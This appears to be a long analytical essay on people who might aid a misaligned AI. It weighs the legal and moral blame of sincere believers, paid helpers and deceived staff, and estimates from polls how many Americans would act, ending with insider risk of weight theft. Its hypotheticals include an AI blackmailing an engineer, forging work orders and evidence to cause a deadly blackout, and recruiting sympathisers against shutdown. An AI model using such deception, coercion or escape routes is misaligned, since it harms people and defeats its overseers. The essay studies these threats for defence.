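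Purpose matters more when one person helps another to commit a crime, because under the Code an accomplice must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. If a colleague lends the believer his access card because he shares her cause, he clearly has that purpose. If he sells her the card and doesn't care what she does with it, he can argue that his only purpose was to make money. A helper who shares the cause may therefore be easier to convict as an accomplice than a paid helper who knew just as much.

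The Code also fits AI systems badly. Its definition of a "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, companies and associations, so on a plain reading nobody can be an AI's accomplice. Prosecutors could still charge the engineers with what they did themselves. Deceived engineers are a harder case, because the Code holds a human responsible for tricking an innocent person into committing a crime, but there may be nobody to convict when an AI does the same.

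### Where law and morality part

Criminal law pays less attention to motive than ordinary morality does. The same Washington commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* treats a person's ulterior motive as separate from their purpose. Killing a patient to save a friend and killing one to pay for a car can be the same crime, although most people would think worse of the second killer. A judge can sometimes consider motive when sentencing.

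Law and morality also differ over threats. The Code excuses someone who gives in to unlawful force, or a threat of it, that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. The law should not condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances, according to a commentary published by the Hawaii State Legislature. A father who fears for his daughter's life has a good chance of meeting this test, but a man whom an AI blackmails over an affair does not, because a threat to expose him is not a threat of force.

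Australia's federal code has no such limit. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the threatened harm can be of any kind, but the person's response has to be reasonable. Renting a server to hide an affair might conceivably count as reasonable, but letting a patient die to hide one would not. Morally, the blackmailed man is somewhere between the frightened father and the paid helper, since he too puts his own interests ahead of someone's life.

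Both codes limit the duress defence for a believer who changes her mind too late. Suppose she joins a group that plans sabotage for an AI, loses her faith, and then carries out an attack because other members threaten her. The Australian defence does not apply if the threat comes from people she joined in order to commit that kind of offence. The American defence fails if she recklessly put herself in a situation where threats were likely. She may deserve more sympathy than these rules allow if she was 19 and lonely when she joined.

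### When the believer thinks she is right

A sincere belief that the power cut was right would not protect the believer in court. Under the Code, not knowing that something is a crime is rarely a defence. People may break the law to prevent a greater harm, but that harm must actually be greater. Philosophers disagree about whether sincerity should protect her from moral blame.

Gideon Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, argued that it sometimes should. He imagined an ordinary lord in ancient Sumer who buys and sells slaves at a time when nobody has ever objected to slavery. The lord is doing something terrible, but it would have taken a moral genius to see it. Rosen's argument goes roughly like this:

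1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. This is true of ignorance about right and wrong as well as ignorance of facts.
3. She is to blame for her ignorance only if she failed to take reasonable care over her beliefs, for example by asking questions and stopping to think.
4. A person can take reasonable care and still reach a false moral belief.
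5. So some people who do terrible things are not to blame for them.

Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, later defended the principle in print.

The believer cannot use the Sumerian lord's excuse, because she has heard all her life that killing is wrong. But Rosen would also excuse some people who know the arguments against what they do. He supposes that President Truman was wrong to bomb Hiroshima but had weighed the reasons as carefully as such a grave decision required. Rosen thinks that Truman would then not be to blame. A believer who had spent years testing successionism against its best critics might claim the same excuse, but one who had discussed it only with her chatbot could not.

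Other believers would lose the excuse because of why they believe. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams points out that people who benefit from a wrong practice often fail to see that it is wrong because they don't want to. If Jan Kulveit is right that successionism comforts people who build AI, some of them may be ignorant in this way. Another warning sign, which Katsafanas credits to Joshua DiPaolo, is that fanatics treat disagreement as a threat to their identity instead of a reason to reconsider.

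Elizabeth Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, rejects Rosen's second step. Both accept that if Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, reasonably believing that it is sugar, she is not to blame for poisoning him. Rosen concludes that blameless ignorance excuses. Harman thinks Anne is innocent for a narrower reason. Anne doesn't know that she is poisoning anyone, or even risking it, so nothing she knows about her act could make her blameworthy. A slaveholder does know that he is enslaving people, and Harman thinks this is enough to blame him, whatever he believes about slavery. By the same reasoning, the believer is to blame because she knew that cutting the power would kill the patient.

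Harman supports this with examples of people whom Rosen's argument would excuse. One is a man who kills an abortion doctor because he believes, after long and serious thought, that he ought to prevent abortions this way. Harman finds it deeply implausible that he is blameless. A believer who kills to save an AI resembles him, since both kill to protect something whose moral status other people dispute. On the view Harman proposes, people have a duty to believe the moral truths that bear on their actions, and those who fail often do so because they don't care enough about what matters. Some were unlucky in their upbringing, but she thinks bad luck can make someone a worse person without excusing what they do.

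Even so, Harman would not blame every sincere believer equally. She accepts that a blameless mistake about facts can excuse the moral mistake that follows from it. Suppose the AI has used excellent forged evidence to convince the engineer that it contains a million conscious minds and that a shutdown would kill them. The engineer's main mistake is then about the facts. People who would sacrifice one patient to save a million others might think she acted badly given her evidence, but not monstrously.

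A believer who has doubts cannot use ignorance as an excuse. In another of Harman's cases, Alice thinks there is an even chance that a powder is cyanide and puts it in Bob's coffee anyway. Rosen agrees that her ignorance does not excuse her. Likewise, an engineer who cuts the power while unsure whether doing so is wrong cannot excuse herself by saying she didn't know.

Harman admits that she has not proved her view, which rests largely on the judgement that people like the abortion doctor's killer are to blame. Rosen also relies on judgements about cases. Mason (2015) takes a middle position by distinguishing two kinds of blameworthiness, one for people who know they are doing wrong and another for people whose moral ignorance reveals ill will. The second kind can be weaker or absent if a person grew up in bad circumstances. Excuses can also be partial. Most plausibly, the believer's sincerity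 reduces her blame somewhat but does not remove it, because she knew that somebody would die.

### When the AI produced the conviction

The AI itself may have caused the believer's conviction. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, by De Marco and Cyr, reviews a long debate about people whose values come from someone else. Two of the best-known examples, both from Alfred Mele, are Chuck and Sally. Chuck enjoys killing people, and when he was younger he deliberately trained himself to feel no reluctance about cruelty. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists replaces her values with Chuck's while she sleeps. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that this fits her values perfectly, and does it. Many people blame Chuck but not Sally, even though they now have the same values.

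Philosophers mostly use such cases to argue about determinism, the idea that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Some argue that if Sally is not responsible, then neither is anyone else in a deterministic world, because causes outside their control shaped their values too.

Some philosophers reply that Sally is responsible. Harry Frankfurt held that how freely a person acts does not depend on where her motives came from, which would make the AI's influence on the believer irrelevant. Others look for a difference between Sally and ordinary people. The difference may be what De Marco and others call bypassing, in which a change gets around a person's ability to control her own mental life. This may be a better explanation than the fact that somebody manipulated Sally, because in a variant of the story a freak electromagnetic storm changes a woman called Natalie in the same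 way, and she seems no more responsible than Sally. People like Sally may instead be responsible to a lesser degree.

If people are excused only when an influence bypasses their control over their own beliefs and values, most people whom a chatbot has converted are still responsible. A chatbot cannot rewrite anyone's values overnight. Its user reads its arguments, and she can check them, ask a friend or close the app. Religious converts sometimes change in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, and people generally still hold them responsible for what they do next. An AI could still weaken a user's control by flattering her for months and turning her against her friends. If it lied to her about the facts, she would be partly a deceived helper.

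The idea of brainwashing makes converts sound like Sally. It became popular in the 1950s as an explanation for why some American prisoners in the Korean War collaborated with their captors, although only 21 of several thousand refused to go home. Most sociologists of religion now reject it as an explanation for why people join new movements, partly because most potential recruits decline to join, as did most of the workshop guests Eileen Barker followed. A minority, including Benjamin Zablocki, defended a narrower version, in which intense pressure makes it harder for members to leave.

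American courts have been sceptical too. In 1990 a federal judge in California barred experts from testifying that Scientology had brainwashed Steven Fishman, who was charged with mail fraud. The judge found that scientists did not generally accept the theory. In 1976 a jury convicted the heiress Patty Hearst of helping a revolutionary group rob a bank, although the group had kidnapped her and kept her in a closet. President Carter later shortened her sentence and President Clinton pardoned her, which suggests that many people were uneasy about blaming her fully. The Model Penal Code treats acts under hypnosis as involuntary but has no such rule for persuasion.

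To judge whether a conviction was the believer's own, an investigator could start with her past. If she had campaigned for AI rights for years before she met this system, the system probably strengthened a view she already held. If she had never cared about AI and wanted to die for it six weeks later, the system probably produced most of her conviction. It also matters whether she helped to convince herself, as Chuck did. A user who asks a persona to rid her of her doubts is doing the same.

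The investigator could also show the believer how the AI had persuaded her and see whether she changed her mind. If she gave up the belief on learning that the AI had lied, the belief probably depended on the lies. If she kept it, the result would be harder to interpret, because Sally also approves of her new values.

### Is the believer worse than the paid helper?

The paid engineer knew that the patient would die and did it for $50,000. He had no belief that justified this, and he didn't care. Many people will find him worse than the believer, who at least thought she was saving something precious.

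Rosen's argument leads to the stranger conclusion that someone who knowingly takes what she has no right to may not be to blame. He describes Bonnie, who elbows aside a parent with two small children and steals their taxi. She knows she has no right to it but doesn't think other people's rights count for much. Rosen suggests that this too is a kind of moral ignorance, because she is mistaken about how much other people matter. A virus has rewired her brain and destroyed her concern for morality. She has reconsidered the arguments from Plato to Kant and found them unconvincing, so Rosen thinks she is not to blame.

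If he is right, a paid helper who is sincerely indifferent to other people may have the same excuse as the believer. The helper with the least excuse would be one who knew he should refuse but took the money in a moment of weakness. But that helper is also the most likely to feel guilty, and it seems perverse to blame someone more for having a conscience.

Harman's approach gives a more natural result. Both engineers cared too little about the patient, but the paid one let the patient die for much less. The believer might have refused $50 million to do the same, and cried when she heard the news. This gives her some moral credit.

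Several facts could reverse the ranking. The believer would look worse if she regarded humans as vermin, if she could have saved the AI without endangering anyone but didn't bother to look for a way, or if she was willing to sacrifice a thousand patients where the paid helper would lose his nerve after one. The paid helper would look better if he needed the money for his child's operation. Conviction can come from compassion or contempt, so it doesn't determine by itself which of them is worse.

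### Opinions and acts

Believing that AI should replace humanity does not in itself help any AI. Under the Code, criminal liability cannot rest on "mere thoughts", and liberal states also protect the expression of unpopular opinions. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that the government may not punish people for advocating lawbreaking unless they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. European countries allow more restrictions on speech but still protect freedom of thought. A successionist who lectures, publishes essays or campaigns for AI rights is therefore exercising a right, even if the result would benefit a misaligned AI.

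Even a small act can make someone guilty. Somebody who urges a particular engineer to cut the power that night has gone beyond preaching and could be guilty as an accomplice if the engineer does it. Under the Code, agreeing to take part in a crime can be conspiracy, though for less serious crimes at least one conspirator must also do something to carry out the plan. Scouting the substation can count as an attempt if it strongly confirms a criminal purpose. Someone with a legal duty to prevent a crime can also be guilty for doing nothing. For example, a safety officer who noticed the sabotage and kept quiet because he wanted it to succeed could be an accomplice.

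The Code also gives a defence to a conspirator who voluntarily abandons the plan and prevents the crime. Backing out because the police seem to be getting closer does not count as voluntary. A believer who loses her faith and stops the attack could therefore use this defence, while a paid helper who stops it only because he is afraid of getting caught could not.

### When the least guilty do the most harm

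How much harm people do can have little to do with how much they are to blame. Suppose the deceived engineer controls the grid for a whole region and the forged work order covers 40 hospitals. She could cause dozens of deaths while doing nothing worse than trusting a document that would have fooled anyone. A believer with no access to the grid might long for the same blackout and harm nobody. A government that looked for danger only among people with alarming opinions would overlook the engineer.

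The deceived engineer is innocent only while she remains ignorant. If a nurse calls to tell her that patients are dying and the engineer leaves the power off, she can no longer blame the work order. Under the Code she doesn't have to be certain, because being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless she actually believes it is false.

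## How many people would knowingly side with an AI against other humans?

Nobody knows, and no pollster seems to have asked people directly. Polls on related questions, together with evidence on how rarely people act on extreme opinions, suggest that perhaps a few hundred Americans would break the law today for an AI they knew was acting against other people. This guess is very uncertain, and the true number could be close to zero or in the tens of thousands.

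### What pollsters have asked

Many people sympathise with AI systems that might be able to suffer. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on nationally representative surveys of American adults, one in late 2021 (1,232 people) and two in 2023 (1,169 and 1,099 people). In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, defined as AI that can have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. About 19% thought some existing AI systems were sentient, and another 39% were not sure.

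Support for AI rights need not mean siding with an AI against people. In the same year, 59% thought AI might harm them personally and 69% wanted to ban sentient AI. Since the 38% who supported AI rights and the 69% who wanted a ban add up to more than 100%, some people must want both to protect sentient AI and to prevent its creation.

Anthis and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 167 students watched a video of a human or a robot asking them to sign a petition for robot rights. About 46% said they would sign, and it made no difference whether the human or the robot asked. Agreeing to sign is closer to action than holding an opinion about rights, but signing a petition takes almost no effort and hurts nobody.

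Polls about losing control to AI don't separate people who would welcome it from people who think it could never happen. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,509 American adults were at least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans", while 25% were not concerned at all. The 25% could include both groups, so it is a poor measure of support for an AI takeover.

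In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some of their national parliament's seats to an AI. Some of them were probably expressing their opinion of politicians, and supporting an AI that takes its seats by law is not the same as siding with it against other humans. Americans seem reluctant to let AI decide alone even when it is better at the job. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked them how they would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than humans, 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only a human, and 3% wanted only AI.

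People respect AI's abilities more than they like AI. When YouGov (2026) polled 1,110 American adults in July 2026, 44% said AI was better than humans at answering factual questions. But Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Futurism's *You're Gonna Be Unpopular* describes a poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Fortune (2026) noted that this made AI less popular than either President Trump or the country's immigration enforcement agency. These polls measure feelings about AI in general, though, and someone who dislikes the AI industry may still be devoted to their own chatbot.

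### What AI developers say in private

People who build AI may be more sympathetic to it than the public. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has worked on controlling AI since 2012, thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals (*My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, 2024). He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

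Critch's conversations are a weak sample. He did not choose the colleagues he spoke to at random, and he reports no standard question or exact count. If he spoke to 300 people, 1% would be three of them and 10% would be 30. People with strong views on extinction are more likely to discuss it with someone who works on it, and shocking answers are easier to remember than dull ones. Both effects would make his estimate too high. It could also be too low, because developers who knew he opposed succession may have kept quiet.

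Critch's estimate also covers people with very different motives. Some care only about their own goals or their tribe's, and he compares them to tobacco companies that get rich by making other people sick. Such people would be paid helpers at most. Others hate humanity, would sacrifice it for a transhumanist future, are in love with an AI, or see AI systems as humanity's children. These people might become committed helpers. But in the scenario that worries Critch most, companies gradually automate the economy until it no longer needs people, and a small but powerful minority lets this happen without having to break a law or take orders from an AI.

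People's stated views on succession also depend on the future they imagine. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander recalls seeing an unbridgeable gap between Larry Page's values and Elon Musk's, until he thought of some stories in which he would side with Page and others in which he would side with Musk. A developer who welcomes succession in casual conversation may be imagining only the happier kind of future.

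### Careless answers and rare opinions

Ordinary polls cannot reliably measure an opinion that only 1% of people hold, because more than 1% of respondents give false answers. In 2013, Public Policy Polling asked American voters whether shape-shifting reptilian people control the world, and 4% said yes. Some may have meant it, but others were probably joking or not paying attention. Alexander calls this background level of strange answers "Lizardman's constant".

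The problem is worst in opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, often for small payments. In one such survey by Pew, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Researchers can remove some careless respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, but these checks can miss people who pay attention and still give joke answers. The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) polled Americans about AI risk and kept 2,444 of its 2,523 respondents after excluding people who did not consent, did not answer the questions or failed these checks.

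Suppose that a pollster asks whether people would help an AI against other humans, and 5% say yes. If a share *e* of respondents answer at random, half of them will say yes by chance. The share of the others who say yes is then

*s* = (0.05 − *e*/2) / (1 − *e*)

If 6% of respondents answer at random, *s* is about 2%. If 8% do, it is about 1%, and if 10% do, it is zero. The pollster would have to know the share of careless respondents very precisely to tell millions of sympathisers from none.

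Research on political violence shows how much surveys can overstate support. Sean Westwood and colleagues (2022) found that earlier surveys had typically put Americans' support for partisan violence at about 18.5%. When they asked more specific questions and accounted for inattentive respondents, their typical estimate was 2.9%.

The wording of a question can matter as much as carelessness. Rethink Priorities estimated in April 2023 that 48% of American adults expected AI to do more good than harm. A Monmouth University poll three months earlier put the figure at 9%. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have frightened people, and offered fewer possible answers. Rethink Priorities also worried about "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot because they are asked. Few people have thought about whom they would support in a conflict with an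 AI, so many answers would be pseudo-opinions. "Would you help an AI that wants its freedom?" would surely get more support than "Would you help an AI that is killing people?", though both could describe the same system.

Polls could undercount support for an AI because some people are ashamed to admit it. Asking people what they think others believe is one way around this. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 9% said that AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, but on average people guessed that 18% of Americans thought so. Some people may have hidden their own fears, or they may have been bad at guessing.

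A better poll could include a control question by asking half the sample about helping a hostile AI and the other half about helping a hostile alien fleet. People who are joking or answering carelessly should say yes about equally often to either question, so any extra support for the AI would more likely be real. But the poll would still measure only what people say they would do, and if about 5% of each group said yes, it would need roughly 15,000 people per group to measure the difference to within half a percentage point.

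### From opinion to action

Most people who hold an extreme opinion never act on it. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) therefore uses separate pyramids for opinions and actions.

| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feel a personal moral duty to use violence for the cause | Terrorists, who attack civilians |
| Third | Think violence for the cause is justified | Radicals, who break the law for the cause |
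| Second | Believe in the cause but do not justify violence | Activists, who support it legally |
| Bottom | Do not care about the cause | Do nothing |

People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone at the top of one may be at the bottom of the other. McCauley and Moskalenko say that 99% of people with radical ideas never act. They also cite a study of more private thoughts, in which about 45% of college students reported having thought about suicide, but only 5% ever attempted it.

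The same two psychologists later compared opinions with actions in two American groups in *QAnon* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2021). The first group was American Muslims. In repeated polls, about 3% agreed that jihad was a personal moral obligation, which would be about 65,000 adults. (The paper gives 75,000, but 3% of its 2.15 million adult Muslims is 64,500.) Fewer than 100 American Muslims had links to terrorism between 2016 and 2018, or at most one for every 650 who agreed.

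The second group is people who accept the central claim of QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Satan-worshipping elites who run a child sex ring are trying to control politics and the media. In a 2020 poll, 17% of American adults agreed with this claim, or about 36 million people by the paper's estimate. By 24 February 2021, researchers had found only 56 QAnon followers, including those who broke into the Capitol that January, who had committed a crime for the cause, or about one in 640,000 believers.

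These ratios have problems. One of the polls of American Muslims had only 211 respondents, so 3% would be about six people, and careless answers could account for all of them. The QAnon count came only seven weeks after the Capitol riot, when the police were still identifying rioters. Neither count includes people who were never caught.

The ratios differ about a thousandfold, largely because the questions were different. Someone can believe that elites run a child sex ring without being committed to doing anything about it, but believing in a personal duty to fight is much closer to having a plan. Believing that AI deserves rights is more like the first belief, and saying "I would help it against other people" is more like the second.

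McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that who acts may depend more on means and opportunity than on motivation. Humam al-Balawi supported jihad online for months but did nothing until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan as its agent. He then blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan. An AI could give its sympathisers an opportunity much more easily, by telling each one which server to rent. Renting a server is also much easier than making a bomb, so more of them might act than the figures for terrorism suggest.

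Some people take radical action without holding radical opinions. McCauley and Moskalenko list love, the attraction of risk and status, and a slippery slope of small steps among the reasons. A poll about AI succession would miss anyone who helped an AI companion out of love.

### An estimate from above

One way to estimate the number of committed helpers is to start with all American adults, about 270 million people, and narrow that down. Committed helpers here are those who would do something illegal today to help an AI system, knowing that it was acting against other people. Suppose a poll found 5% willing to help such an AI. Every percentage and ratio in the table is an assumption.

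| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they would help | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Careless or joking answers | 4.9% | 4% | 2% |
| Sincere supporters | 0.1%, or 270,000 people | 1%, or 2.7 million | 3%, or 8.1 million |
| Share of supporters who would act | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| **Committed helpers** | **About 3** | **2,700** | **81,000** |

The high figure for sincere supporters matches the 3% in the Quinnipiac poll who would let AI read their scans without a human. Backing an AI against one's neighbours is a much more extreme position, so it is unlikely to have more support than that. The high figure for action follows McCauley and Moskalenko's claim that 99% never act. The middle figure is a little below the rate of action among American Muslims who considered jihad a duty, and the low figure is between that rate and QAnon's.

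The estimated number of helpers depends most on the share who would act. Changing only the share of sincere supporters in the middle case gives 270 to 8,100 helpers, while changing only the share who would act gives 27 to 27,000. Even a perfect opinion poll would therefore leave most of the uncertainty.

### An estimate from below

The other way is to start with people already attached to an AI and ask how many would go further. This estimate uses the figures for Spiralism and #Keep4o, which cover people from many countries. It leaves out the couple of thousand members that Way of the Future claimed, because there is no sign of them. The shares who would act are again assumptions, set higher than in the first estimate because these people have already given time to a chatbot or a campaign.

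| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached people | 381 accounts in Lai's #Keep4o sample | 10,000 Spiralism cases | 190,000 daily users of GPT-4o before its removal |
| Share who would act | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| **Committed helpers** | **0 or 1** | **100** | **9,500** |

The high case is generous, since many of GPT-4o's remaining users probably just liked how it wrote. But this method also misses people who keep their devotion private and successionists who aren't attached to a chatbot.

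A reasonable guess is that a few hundred Americans would become committed helpers, since that falls between the two middle cases, 100 and 2,700. Ten or 10,000 would not be very surprising either. A few hundred is about one in every 500,000 to a million American adults.

### What would change the number

Ordinary growth would change the number of committed helpers slowly. If they multiplied as fast as the Mormons did, their number would double in about 20 years. A sudden change would have to come from the AI itself or from how people reacted to it.

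Anthis and colleagues asked how much moral concern people should show for different kinds of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Human-like companion robots averaged 3.3, complex language algorithms 2.9 and video game characters 2.5. About 46% agreed that it was wrong to physically damage robots or AIs without their consent, rising to 65% for sentient ones. An AI that seemed human and persuaded people that it could suffer would therefore start with more sympathy.

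An AI might gain more helpers by taking up a cause that people already support, such as independence for their region or an end to factory farming. If a fifth of American adults supported the cause, and only one in 100,000 of those supporters would break the law to help, the AI would have about 540 helpers. None of them would need to care about AI. They would be harder to recognise as the AI's supporters, because they would look like any other activists for the cause.

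If an AI killed many people and everyone knew it, most of its sympathisers would probably abandon it. Some would stay, just as about three-quarters of British Communists stayed in their party after 1956. Harsh measures against everyone who had ever praised the AI could win it back some support. Moskalenko and McCauley warn that suppressing radical opinions can create grievances and radicalise people who would otherwise have stayed neutral.

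**Greater dependence on AI.** According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 68% of Americans use AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024. Yet in Pew's surveys, the share who were more excited than concerned about AI fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2025. Dependence could make a shutdown harder even if people don't like AI. A diabetic whose insulin pump relies on an AI has a strong reason to keep it running, whatever she thinks of its aims. She would be acting out of fear for her life, like a coerced helper, and would probably stop objecting to a shutdown if she could get another pump. Millions of people might object for similar reasons, even if the number of committed helpers stayed the same.

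### Access matters more than numbers

Most of the few hundred people in this estimate would have no access to an AI's weights, but one sympathetic employee might. Suppose 200 people at an AI company can copy the weights. Critch's estimate implies that between two and 20 of them would be okay with human extinction. If one in 100 of those would act, the chance that at least one person with access would help the AI is between 2% and 18%.

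Outsiders pose a smaller risk of stealing the weights than insiders do, even when there are many more of them. If each of the 2,700 helpers in the middle case had a one-in-a-million chance of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 0.3%. The company's security would have to stop more than six out of seven willing insiders to reduce even the lower figure of 2% to that level.

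Stricter controls on copying would reduce the danger from insiders too. If the company let only 20 people copy the weights instead of 200, the higher figure would fall from 18% to 2%.
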